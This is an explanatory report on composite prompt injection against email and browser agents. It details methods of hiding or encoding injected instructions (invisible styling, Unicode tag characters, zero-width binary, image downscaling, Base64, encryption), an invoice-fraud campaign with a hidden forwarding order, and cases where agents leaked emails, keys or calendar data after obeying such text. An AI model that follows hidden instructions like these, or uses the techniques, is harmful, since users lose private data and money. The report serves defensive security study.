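# Composite prompt injection attacks on email and browser agents

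## What is a composite prompt injection attack?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it as though it came from someone entitled to give it. If an assistant reads email or web pages, the attacker can send a message or publish a page and wait for the assistant to read it, without needing access to the victim's account. Most researchers call this *indirect* prompt injection. A *composite* attack combines the injected instruction with at least one other technique in the same content, such as styling that hides the words from a human recipient or an encoding that a mail filter does not decode.

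An attacker's gain depends on what the assistant can do. Someone who misleads a chatbot that only answers questions gets a wrong answer. An *agent* is a language model that reads content and calls software tools in a loop to carry out a user's task, using that user's permissions. An attacker who misleads an agent with access to a mailbox may obtain private messages or deliver a false invoice to the people who pay invoices.

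### How an agent reads and acts

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread mail and draft a reply to each message. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on defending agents, use this case and write the loop down formally. At step $t$ the model receives a context

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the model's own earlier actions, and the $O$ terms are observations, meaning everything the tools have returned so far. (The developer's standing instructions, the "system prompt", normally sit in front of all this.) The model then produces its next action by sampling, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model's policy: the probabilities it gives to possible next actions when it has that context in front of it.

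An action can contain ordinary prose, tool calls, or both. A tool call is structured text that gives a function's name and arguments, such as a "send email" function with a recipient and a body. The model only writes the call. Conventional software around it parses the call, runs the function with the user's credentials, and appends the result to the context, which becomes $H_{t+1}$. The model then runs again on the longer context. The loop stops when the model produces an output without a tool call, which the user sees as the answer.

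On the first pass, the email assistant's model outputs a call that fetches the unread messages, and the software returns the text of, say, twelve emails. These are now in the same context as the user's request, and the model's next action depends on all of it. If one of the emails came from an attacker, the observation $O_t$ has become a tampered $O'_t$ and the context a tampered $H'_{t+1}$, but the policy $\pi$ has not changed. He and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot alter the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's message, and the attack does not require changing any of them. It succeeds if the agent's later actions complete the attacker's task, $T_m$, which experimenters usually check by looking for the necessary tool calls in the log.

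Sometimes $T_m$ requires a tool that the user's task does not, as when the user asks for a summary and the agent transfers money. He and colleagues call this an attack on control flow. In an attack on data flow, the agent calls only the tools the user's task requires, but with arguments the attacker chose. For example, the user asks the agent to post a document on a website, and the agent posts the attacker's text there. Data-flow attacks are generally harder to stop, because a developer cannot remove a tool that the user's task needs.

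### Instructions and data in one stream

Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from a company that sells email filtering, calls prompt injection "roughly analogous" to SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a careless program pastes it into a query. Programmers have largely solved this problem by sending the query and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never parses a value as a command. Prompt injection is a similar attack, but the same remedy doesn't work for a language model, because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments) and processes both with the same computation.

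Developers use special markers to show where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and which text came back from a tool, and they train models to weigh these parts differently. But this is a learned tendency, and no software enforces it. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of model safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the system prompt as text that models trust more than user messages, and tool definitions and tool results as a channel that models "sometimes treat as more authoritative than user input". A stranger's email reaches the agent as a tool result, so the model may give it more authority than the user's own request.

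An injected instruction may not be recognisable by its wording either. He and colleagues give an example that got past PromptArmor, a detector for injected instructions. It reads like routine company procedure, in which the arrival of a new colleague calls for an audit, and the audit requires sending the company's chat messages to an outside website. It contains no stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. In their experiments, many defences stopped nearly every attack that used such phrases but gave only limited protection against instructions written as routine workflow.

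A better detector would help with that, but not with a second difficulty, which is that users often want an agent to act on what it reads. He and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to complete the to-do list in a file. Anyone who can edit the file can then direct the agent by adding an item, without any trickery. He and colleagues reasonably leave this case outside the scope of their defence, since the user has handed over the authority. In a milder case, the user asks the agent to read a web page and write to Alice if the page is in English, and otherwise to Bob. The page's owner may legitimately determine which of them gets the email, but should not be able to cause an email to Carol. Probably the hardest part of the problem is that whether the agent should act on a sentence in a document depends on what the user meant, which even a perfect detector of commands could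 not determine from the sentence alone.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) gave the first systematic account of attacks in which someone other than the user puts instructions in text that an application retrieves, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for them. Earlier work by Perez and colleagues had shown that a user could hijack the goal of an application built on GPT-3 or extract its hidden instructions, and researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues produced the first taxonomy of the threats and built working attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications running on GPT-4. Their central argument was that letting a model process retrieved text is like letting a computer run a stranger's program. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks were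 possible, but not how often they would work.

Greshake and colleagues outlined much of what came later. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker plants text on a page and waits for a search to retrieve it, from active delivery by email. They found that text on a web page could steer Bing Chat's browser sidebar even when the user could not see it. They predicted that attackers would encode instructions to get past filters and use a short first injection to make the model fetch a longer one. They also identified email clients as likely to spread worms, since a client that both reads and sends mail can receive an injected instruction and pass it on.

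Sources use the terms "direct" and "indirect" injection in two different senses. Greshake and colleagues call an injection indirect when it arrives through content that the application retrieves, rather than through the user's own typing. Sublime Security classifies attacks by purpose. On its page, a "direct" injection tries to get an agent to take some action, and an "indirect" one tries to fool a security tool into passing a malicious email as harmless. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* follows Sublime's usage in reporting on its research. An email that causes an agent to forward a message is therefore indirect in the academic sense and direct in Sublime's. This report uses the academic sense throughout.

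### Jailbreaks and injections

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, and either can occur without the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak gets a model to do something that its safety training or its developer's rules forbid. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them, as if that person had the user's authority.

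One technique in FAR.AI's collection is a jailbreak with no injection. The tester shows the model an excerpt from an invented technical "protocol book" in which a later chapter has gaps. The earlier chapters set the subject and tone, and the forbidden request appears as the missing passage that the model is to fill in. The attack involves no injection because the instructions come from the user, whom the model is supposed to follow, but it is still a jailbreak because the user wants forbidden content.

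Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, describes an injection with no jailbreak. A user of Superhuman, an email product with a built-in assistant, asks for a summary of recent mail. One untrusted email contains an injected instruction that makes the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to a Google Form the attacker controls. The assistant sends the data in the web address of an image, which the product allowed to load from Google's domain. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw. Reading mail and producing a formatted answer are both part of the assistant's job. Even a model trained flawlessly to refuse help with weapons or malware could do this, because nothing in the request belongs to a forbidden category.

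Lecture slides on agent safety from UT Austin contain an invented example that comes close to combining prompt injection and jailbreaking. An email that looks like a missed-delivery notice contains hidden text addressed to the AI assistant. The text tells the assistant to drop its current task and act as an expert in disk cleaning, and falsely claims that the user has run out of space. These instructions steer the assistant towards using the shell, the program through which an agent can run commands on the user's computer. This is an injection because the instructions come from a stranger. The assigned role and the false emergency are familiar jailbreaking techniques for making a dangerous action look appropriate. If the developer has also forbidden the agent to run commands that arrive by email, the attacker must both assume the user's authority and get the agent to break the developer's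 rule.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections need different defences. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little against an injected instruction to forward an invoice, because forwarding invoices is routine office work. A model that scores well on jailbreak tests may therefore still be easy to inject. An agent that ignored every instruction in its retrieved content would still need a defence against malicious users.

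### Composite attacks and attack chains

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI call each distinct attack technique a *primitive* and any combination of two or more primitives a *composite*. What they run and score is a *variant*, a composite with every detail fixed, down to whether a block of structured data is in JSON or XML.

Primitives serve different purposes. A *core strategy* carries the attacker's request and can work as an attack by itself, as the protocol book with the missing chapter does. An *augmentation* strengthens an attack without carrying the request, for example through a persona, an appeal to false authority, or invented earlier exchanges in which the model appears to have complied. A *transformation* changes the form of the content, for example by encoding the text or turning it into an image. The attacker may use it to get the request past an external filter or to put the request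 in a form that the model's safety training covered less well. *Follow-ups* are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first response.

The collection has 67 primitives: 23 core strategies, 21 augmentations, 17 transformations and 6 follow-ups. That may not sound like many, but 21 augmentations that an attacker can switch on or off independently already give about two million settings. Timm and colleagues put the total at more than $10^8$ variants, even after discarding invalid combinations and allowing at most one transformation in each. No defender can list them all, and FAR.AI itself tested only a sample. (Whether a combination works *better* than its parts is a separate, empirical matter.)

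These definitions need some adjustment to fit email and browser agents, because Timm and colleagues studied misuse by the model's user. Their attacker can write the system prompt, invent a conversation history, define tools and send follow-ups after seeing a reply. Someone who emails a stranger's agent controls only part of one tool result and usually never sees how the model responds. Injection also involves a human recipient, absent from the jailbreak setting, who might notice something odd. Hiding text from the recipient doesn't change the words the model reads, so it is not quite a transformation in FAR.AI's sense. It is better to treat *concealment* (hiding text from people while software can still read it) and *encoding* (rewriting text in another recoverable form) as separate techniques, since they work against different readers.

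A composite attack is also different from an *attack chain*. "Composite" describes what is in the content the attacker delivers, while "chain" describes the successive steps by which that content leads to harm, each passing a different control. In the Superhuman case, an email arrived, the assistant read it and put private text into an image address, the product loaded the image, and a Google Form stored the data. That chain would have been just as long if the email had contained the instruction in plain, visible text and used no other technique. Conversely, an elaborate encoded role-play typed into a chatbot is a composite attack with hardly any chain, since any harm is in the first reply.

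Someone inspecting the email can see a composite attack, though they may need the right tools. They may be able to see a chain only if they can connect the email with the tool call and the tool call with its result. The UT Austin slides describe a chain as a series of routine steps that together give a stranger access to your shell.

### The invoice fraud of October 2026

On 22 October 2026 Sublime Security observed a campaign that had both features. It published its account four days later as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, and the newsletter article *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) relays the details.

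The underlying fraud is old. Criminals pose as an executive or a supplier and press finance staff to pay a false invoice. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million such emails aimed at human readers. The sender impersonated the chief executives of the target companies and asked their accounts-payable departments for nearly $50,000. To make the request credible, each email included a fabricated invoice and a forwarded thread between the executive and the software company ServiceNow, which the sender also impersonated.

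The visible part of the October emails followed the same pattern. They carried invoices for around $88,000 in the name of a North American cybersecurity company. The attacker used the display names and text to pose as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's own organisation, added a fake reply chain to suggest that a conversation was already under way, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Most recipients were financial controllers. The attacker designed this layer to deceive the controller, and it could have worked even if the organisation used no AI.

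Beneath it was a second message. To hide it from the controller, the attacker had put it in an HTML element with tiny white type in a box of zero height and width, and had added an attribute that makes screen readers skip it. A program that reads the email's source can still read the message, and a controlled test by the security company Forcepoint shows that text hidden in HTML can reach a model and change its output. Forcepoint gave an AI email summariser a clean message and an injected one, ten times each. All ten summaries of the clean message gave the real deadline and the real contact's name. None of the summaries of the injected message did, and all ten included a sum of money that never appeared in the clean runs.

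The attacker then encoded the hidden message in Unicode tag characters, a block of normally invisible characters that mirrors ASCII text one for one. Software can turn them back into letters by simple arithmetic, and some models can read them unaided. The HTML had already hidden the text from the controller, but a filter or an analyst searching the source would still have found an instruction in plain English. After encoding, a search for suspicious words finds nothing unless someone first normalises the text, that is, converts it to a standard form. This layer therefore seems to have been meant to evade security software. Criminals also use the same characters in attacks that don't target a model. Microsoft (2026), in a separate post that month, reported that a detection rule it had written to find hidden prompt injections in email had instead found finance-themed phishing, whose senders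 were using the characters to get past filters.

The encoding was meant to hide the instruction, but it also reduced the number of agents that could follow it. The instruction never reaches an agent whose software strips invisible characters or whose model cannot decode them. The encoding also helped expose the campaign. According to Trent, Sublime's system detected it partly because of the tag characters and the hidden instruction in the HTML, along with more traditional signs such as a financial request from a first-time sender and the fabricated thread.

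The decoded message was a single instruction to forward the email, with its PDF attachment unchanged, to an address at the target company's own domain. The address began with "ap.confirm", where "ap" presumably stood for accounts payable, followed by a plus sign and a variation on the financial controller's username. Many mail systems, including many that run on Google's or Microsoft's services, treat the text after a plus sign as a tag and deliver the message to the mailbox named before it. Trent infers that the attacker hoped an accounts-payable process, or another agent working there, would act on the forwarded invoice. This is a sensible guess at the motive, but the plan depended on the company having such a mailbox, and the attacker may not have known whether it did.

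In FAR.AI's terms, the forwarding order is the core strategy and the tag characters are a transformation. The hidden text has no obvious augmentation, such as a persona, a threat or a claim of authority. The visible email has plenty, and an agent reads that part too, so the impersonation of the chief executive may have influenced the model as well as the controller. None of this is a jailbreak, because forwarding an invoice breaks no safety rule and the order didn't ask for secrets or a new payment.

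Several steps still had to succeed for the automated route to result in a payment. The mail filter had to deliver the message. The software that prepares emails for the agent had to leave the hidden element and the tag characters in place, and the model had to decode the characters and treat the result as a task. The agent then needed a forwarding tool it could use without asking the financial controller. Finally, accounts payable had to accept and pay the invoice. Forwarding would have made this last step more likely, because the invoice would have come from the financial controller's mailbox and not from an unknown outsider. A rule against automatic forwarding to external addresses would not have applied, because the destination was inside the company.

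The forwarding would have looked more or less unusual depending on what the controller used the agent for. If the controller had asked only for summaries, forwarding was an extra action, which He and colleagues call a control-flow attack, and removing the forwarding tool would have prevented it. If the agent regularly forwarded invoices to accounts payable, the attacker needed only to supply a false invoice and perhaps a different address, and the tool call would have looked like the agent's others that day.

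Using two messages also gave the attack a second chance if one failed. The controller might still pay if the agent did nothing, and an agent might already have forwarded the invoice even if the controller was suspicious. Other criminals used the same approach that month. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate both people and AI assistants. The October invoices differ from most earlier cases because they demanded an action. As recently as June, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026), written for Sublime, reported that almost all the injections the company was seeing in real traffic were attempts to make AI security tools return a harmless verdict.

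Sublime tried the October message on several models, which Trent does not name. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and others recognised it as an injection and recommended reporting the message. The models that included it had read the hidden order despite the double hiding and, at least in the summary, treated it as part of the email's contents. The models that never mentioned it may not have received it in readable form, or may have read it and left it out. Their summaries also cannot show what they would have done with a forwarding tool. Trent reports no case, in Sublime's tests or at any company that received the emails, of an agent forwarding the invoice.

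## Which hidden or encoded text can a model still read?

Several programs process a web page or an email like the October invoice. One displays it to the user, another may be a filter that scans it for signs of an attack, and a third converts it to text for the model. Each keeps different parts of the content, so an attacker can hide text from the user, the filter or both while still getting it to the model.

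The methods can be grouped by whether they hide text from people, filters or both. Invisible styling and HTML comments hide it from people. Look-alike letters and split words get past filters, while people read them without noticing anything odd. Unicode tag characters hide text from both. Base64 and ciphers also get past filters, and in 2023 they often got past the models' own safety training. The table assumes a simple filter that searches the raw text without first decoding or normalising it.

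| Method | What a person sees | What the filter sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text styled to be invisible | Nothing | The plain words | The plain words, unless software removes hidden elements first |
| HTML comments and metadata | Usually nothing | The plain words | The plain words, if it gets the raw source |
| Unicode tag characters | Nothing | Unusual characters, no words | Tokens that some models can decode |
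| Zero-width binary | Nothing | A long run of two or so invisible characters | Tokens that models rarely decode without running code |
| Look-alike letters, split words | Ordinary words | Words that match nothing on its list | Unusual tokens, often still understandable |
| Base64 and simple ciphers | Gibberish | Gibberish | Gibberish that a capable model can decode |
| Encrypted text | Gibberish | Gibberish | Gibberish, until the agent runs code to decrypt it |
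| Another language | Foreign text | No words from an English list | Text it understands |
| Words in an image | The words | No text | A picture whose words it can read |
| Words that appear on downscaling | A harmless picture | No text | A smaller picture with readable words |

### Text hidden from people

The most common way to hide text in a document is to match its colour to the background, according to *PhantomLint* (2025), a paper on detecting hidden prompts. The trick is much older than language models. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, recalls that website owners once used white text on white pages to influence search engines. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* describes a plaintiff who hid an instruction in a court filing telling any AI model that reviewed it to side with him,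 but was caught because the text had strange white spaces.

A style rule can hide text on a web page by removing its element from the layout, which leaves no gap. The page's author can also shrink the text, make it transparent, clip it, move it off the screen or cover it with a picture. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on real websites, lists several of these methods with examples of each.

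A program that simply collects the characters between HTML tags still reads text hidden by styling, because it never works out what a browser would draw. Determining what is visible takes some effort. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026), a study of sites that serve different content to AI agents, rendered each page and tested every piece of text for font size, clipping, position and colour contrast. For pages fetched without a browser, it could only approximate those tests.

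Text in an HTML comment is hidden without any styling, because comments are notes for people editing the source and browsers never display them. Pages also contain image descriptions, labels for screen readers and metadata for search engines, most of which an ordinary visitor doesn't see. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that HTML comments carry almost all the hidden text in discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Most hidden text has an innocent purpose, so its presence alone doesn't indicate an attack.

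*When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested comments in a *Skill*, a file that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. The user asked the agent to format some code. The Skill was either clean or contained an added comment telling the agent to list the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords), read credential files and send data to an outside server. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air both proposed at least one of these actions when the comment was present and none when it was absent. When a short prompt told them to treat Skills as untrusted, both models pointed out the suspicious text instead of proposing the actions.

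Wang and colleagues report a single yes or no for each model and condition, and the tools never ran. A Skill is also an unusually favourable place for an attacker, since an agent reads it to learn what to do. But an agent can also follow instructions in untrusted web content. Crosley's *Silent Egress* describes a February 2026 experiment in which an agent fetched a page with an instruction in its title metadata. The agent sent the user's API key, a credential for a software service, to an outside address and then reported that it had finished the task.

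A PDF's text layer, which software can extract, can also differ from the visible page. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) used this in a harmless experiment with an algebra quiz. Two versions looked identical in print, with five questions and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained a sixth question (an ordinary quadratic equation) and several notes to an AI solver, one of which asked it to identify itself. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet.

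Both assistants solved the sixth question and remarked that it came from the text layer, but neither complied with the notes. Codex acknowledged the extra question, wrote that it treated notes aimed at an AI as document content and not as instructions, and then solved the question. Howard ran each condition once per assistant, so the experiment gives no failure rate. Still, the assistants seem to have recognised the commands as foreign while accepting extra work that resembled the user's task.

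A model can also read a hidden instruction without obeying it. Search Engine World's *Hidden Prompt Injection vs. Twelve AI Assistants*, a small June 2026 test by a trade site, used an instruction with deliberately obvious wording. One assistant obeyed it and three warned the user. The others may have ignored the instruction or never received it.

An attacker can also hide text from the model while showing it to the user. The security company LayerX built a page whose HTML contained video-game fan fiction, but a custom font displayed those characters as steps that, if followed, would give an attacker control of the visitor's computer. An assistant that checked the page's HTML for danger would read only the story.

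### Words inside images

A filter that searches text will miss words an attacker puts in a picture unless it first runs optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of words into text. A model that accepts images can read the words directly, and browser agents that work from screenshots read whole pages this way. But the user can normally see the words too.

Many AI products shrink large images before passing them to the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, exploited this step with pictures that looked harmless at full size and showed readable instructions only after the product had shrunk them.

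The attack depends on how software shrinks a picture. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps some pixels and discards the others. If it reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in sixteen, so fifteen sixteenths of what the person sees have no effect on the result. A more refined method, bicubic scaling, computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the sixteen old pixels around it:

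$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of an old pixel and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights are unequal, so a few pixels largely determine the result. The researchers changed those pixels in the dark parts of a photograph, which altered the small version a lot but the large version very little. The right changes depend on the scaling method and even on the software library, so the researchers first had to send test patterns to each product to identify what it used.

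In Trail of Bits' main demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When shrunk, the picture showed an instruction to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The assistant did so through Zapier, a service that connects applications, whose default configuration approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits also got the technique to work on Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark, but did not report success rates. Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size picture instead of the shrunken one, so even a careful user would have missed the instruction.

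In the Gemini CLI case, the user had no preview of the image that the model received, and the software did not ask for confirmation before sending private data. Trail of Bits recommends adding both safeguards, and would prefer products to limit upload size and not shrink images at all. The problem extends beyond images, since any conversion that happens after the user has looked at the input could introduce new content. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the researchers' Black Hat Europe presentation, applied the same approach to audio.

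### Invisible characters

Unicode, the standard for computer text, gives each character a number called a code point, which programmers write in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". The tag characters occupy U+E0000 to U+E007F. Unicode's designers intended them to mark the language of a text but later largely abandoned that use. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales still use them. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that England's flag is a black-flag emoji followed by tag characters for "gbeng" and a closing tag. Software that deletes every tag character therefore turns these emojis into plain black flags.

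To write a letter as a tag character, software adds 0xE0000 (917,504 in decimal) to its ASCII code, and to recover the letter it subtracts the same number. A second method, zero-width binary, uses characters that have no width on the screen. The attacker writes each letter's ASCII code as eight binary digits, then substitutes a zero-width space for each 0 and a zero-width non-joiner for each 1. For the word "tea":

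| Letter | ASCII code | Tag character | Eight binary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0x74 | U+E0074 | 01110100 |
| e | 0x65 | U+E0065 | 01100101 |
| a | 0x61 | U+E0061 | 01100001 |

"Tea" therefore takes three tag characters or 24 zero-width characters. Other pairs of invisible characters work equally well. *Zero-Width Steganography*, a developer's account from February 2026, describes a post that used a different pair on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The hidden message was an instruction for agents to upvote the post and follow its author.

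Variation selectors, a third group, normally change how the preceding character looks, for instance by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. After an ordinary letter, they have no visible effect. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so each selector can stand for one byte of hidden text.

All these characters reach the model because its *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens, processes the characters in the file, not how they look on screen. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted the tokens for every variation selector. GPT-4's tokeniser turned 92% of them into four tokens each, and Llama 3.1's turned 91% into three. A single invisible character can take up more of the model's input than a common English word, and it survives copying and pasting.

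Models weren't built to read tag characters as letters, and early observers were surprised that they could. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes the researcher Joseph Thacker, who called it "mind-blowing" that GPT-4 and Claude Opus understood them. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes a non-malicious use, which is to put tag characters in assignment briefs so that a teacher can recognise an answer from a student who pasted the brief into a chatbot.

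### How often models decode invisible instructions

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) measured how often models obey instructions written in tag characters or zero-width binary. Graves wrote 30 trivia questions and hid an instruction in each one to give a particular wrong answer. The answers were harmless, so a model had no safety reason to refuse. An output counted as compliant only if it contained the hidden answer and not the correct one.

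For each encoding, Graves tried four levels of hint. At the first, the model had no sign that the question contained hidden text. At the second, Graves listed the code points in the system prompt and told the model that they encoded an instruction, but didn't explain how. The third level gave the full decoding rules. The fourth gave the same rules but changed the hidden message into an aggressive command to disregard earlier instructions. Two encodings at four levels, plus a control with no hidden text, made nine versions of each question and 270 cases. Graves ran them on five models, with and without a tool for running Python code, usually three times each, and graded 8,308 outputs.

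| Model | Compliance without tools | Compliance with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

A model with the Python tool can convert the characters by arithmetic instead of recognising them, and the compliant outputs typically included code that did this. The increase is large, but the percentages combine all four hint levels, and three of those gave the model help that a stranger's email would not normally provide. Without hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11% with tools, and no model complied more than 1.1% of the time without them. The high rates show that the models could decode the text when told to look for it, but they are not estimates of how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

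Graves calls tool access the largest single factor, but a tool did little for a model that had no reason to use it. An attacker who could write in a tool description or another trusted part of the prompt might give the model a reason, and Graves presents the hinted conditions as a simulation of such an attacker. Every hint arrived separately from the question, so the experiment doesn't show how well a hint inside an untrusted email would work.

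The two providers' models had different weaknesses. With tools and either the code points or the full rules, Claude Opus 4 obeyed every instruction in tag characters but only 48 to 68% of those in zero-width binary. GPT-5.2 obeyed 69 to 70% of the zero-width instructions but almost none in tag characters. Graves suggests that the providers' tokenisers or training data differ. A simpler explanation for GPT-5.2 may be that OpenAI removes tag characters before the model receives them, which would leave nothing for a decoding tool to recover. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, a 2025 security blog post, reports that OpenAI generally deals with tag characters in the model or its API.

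The effect of the aggressive wording is less clear. When it replaced the harmless wording, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Sonnet. The comparison is unfair because the aggressive version always came with full decoding rules, while the published totals imply that the figures for the harmless wording include cases without hints. The hints may account for some or all of Sonnet's increase. Compliance fell for Opus and GPT-5.2 despite the extra help, so the aggressive wording probably did make those two less likely to comply.

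### What products do with invisible characters

Graves called the models through their APIs. A finished product may remove invisible characters before they reach the model, or add code that makes them more dangerous, so the same model can be safe in one product and vulnerable in another.

Embrace The Red's Windsurf post describes a file that looked empty in the Windsurf coding agent but contained tag characters. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the model, the agent read the characters and called a web tool. Windsurf's own SWE-1 model seemed to notice them but couldn't interpret them as instructions. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* reports similar behaviour in Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon had fixed the problem by August 2025. The attack was less reliable than one in ordinary text because the Claude models behind the assistant sometimes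 refused. Adding a short visible request to decode what followed made it more reliable. This request serves the same purpose as Graves's hints, but it makes the attack less well hidden.

In September 2025, the security company FireTail tested how consumer chatbots handle tag characters. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. Google declined to act on FireTail's report. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, by vict0ni, the researcher behind the test, describes a calendar invitation whose title looked ordinary to the user but was different when Gemini described it. FireTail (2026) later tested text hidden behind an emoji. Gemini decoded it, Grok decoded it on a second attempt, and ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not.

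FireTail's result for Claude seems to contradict Graves's, but Graves tested the models directly and FireTail tested a finished chatbot. Products from the same company can also differ. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, from February 2026, tag characters in an otherwise legitimate Skill file caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run a command when the user had switched on automatic approval. When the blogger repeated the test on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, but at about the same time the claude.ai website had no such protection for Skills.

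Results for one model or product therefore go out of date quickly, and all five of Graves's models are now old. The mixed results of Sublime's October 2026 tests at least show that products still handled tag characters differently.

### Text hidden from filters

An attacker who wants to fool only a filter can leave the message readable. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different code point, so a search for the Latin spelling fails. Boucher and colleagues (2022), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that look-alike letters and invisible characters could degrade machine translation, search engines and classifiers for abusive text.

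The phishing emails that Microsoft found with its injection-hunting rule had a single invisible tag space inside words such as "funding". The recipient saw the normal word, but a filter searching for "funding" found "fun", an unknown character and "ding". A classifier that uses a language model can also fail to recognise the word, because its tokeniser may produce rare fragments instead of a familiar token. Microsoft's filter can also take a picture of the message and use OCR to read the words the recipient would see. This restores the split word, but OCR alone would miss an instruction hidden from the recipient.

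Base64 rewrites every three bytes of text as four printable characters, so "tea" becomes "dGVh". ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which turns "tea" into "grn". Neither uses a secret key, and a filter can decode both if its designer planned for them. Translation also hides text from a filter built only for English, though many people can still read the result. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) mentions MultiJail, a test set of English jailbreaks translated by hand into nine other languages.

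Real encryption is harder for a filter, which has to find the key and decrypt the text before it can read anything. A model normally can't read encrypted text either, but an agent with a code tool can decrypt it. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Adversa AI used this to get encrypted text past the first check. The agent then decrypted the text with its own tool and could treat the result as trustworthy internal information. In Grok, an ordinary request to summarise a web page could leak the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and conversation history. The researchers also used the method to jailbreak Gemini.

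The check that failed ran before decryption and did not examine the decrypted text. The researchers withheld details because xAI, which makes Grok, had not acted on their June 2026 report. By late August, Google had partly fixed the vulnerability in Gemini.

### Why encoded requests escaped safety training

In 2023, some models answered requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes this to *mismatched generalisation*. A model first learns from a large, varied collection of text, which probably includes enough Base64 for it to learn to read the encoding. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and narrower set of examples, presumably nearly all in ordinary language. The model can therefore follow a request in Base64 but may not refuse a harmful one written that way.

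Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the safety testing of OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain-text requests and Claude with none. When the researchers encoded the requests in Base64 and asked for the answers in Base64 too, the figures rose to 34% and 38%. When they encoded only the requests, GPT-4 complied with 9%, which is two more requests than in plain text, and Claude still complied with none. Most of the increase therefore depended on having the answers encoded as well.

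GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, was safer against Base64 requests. It complied with 3% of them, and 91% of its answers were unclear, mainly because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13, where 62% of its answers were unclear. Wei and colleagues predicted that later models might learn to follow such ciphers, and that each new ability like this would need its own safety training.

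They could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect. Still, the explanation fits the results well, and researchers continue to use it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the same account and adds that safety training tends to overfit the attack patterns it contains. But the 2023 rates come from models that companies have long since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how current models respond to Base64.

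Wei and colleagues studied jailbreaks, but their explanation could also apply to injection. Developers also train models to ignore commands in retrieved text, and a model that learned this from plain English examples may not ignore commands written in tag characters or Base64. The explanation applies more directly to filters. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, an injection classifier that runs on a smaller model may be unable to decode an instruction that the agent can read.

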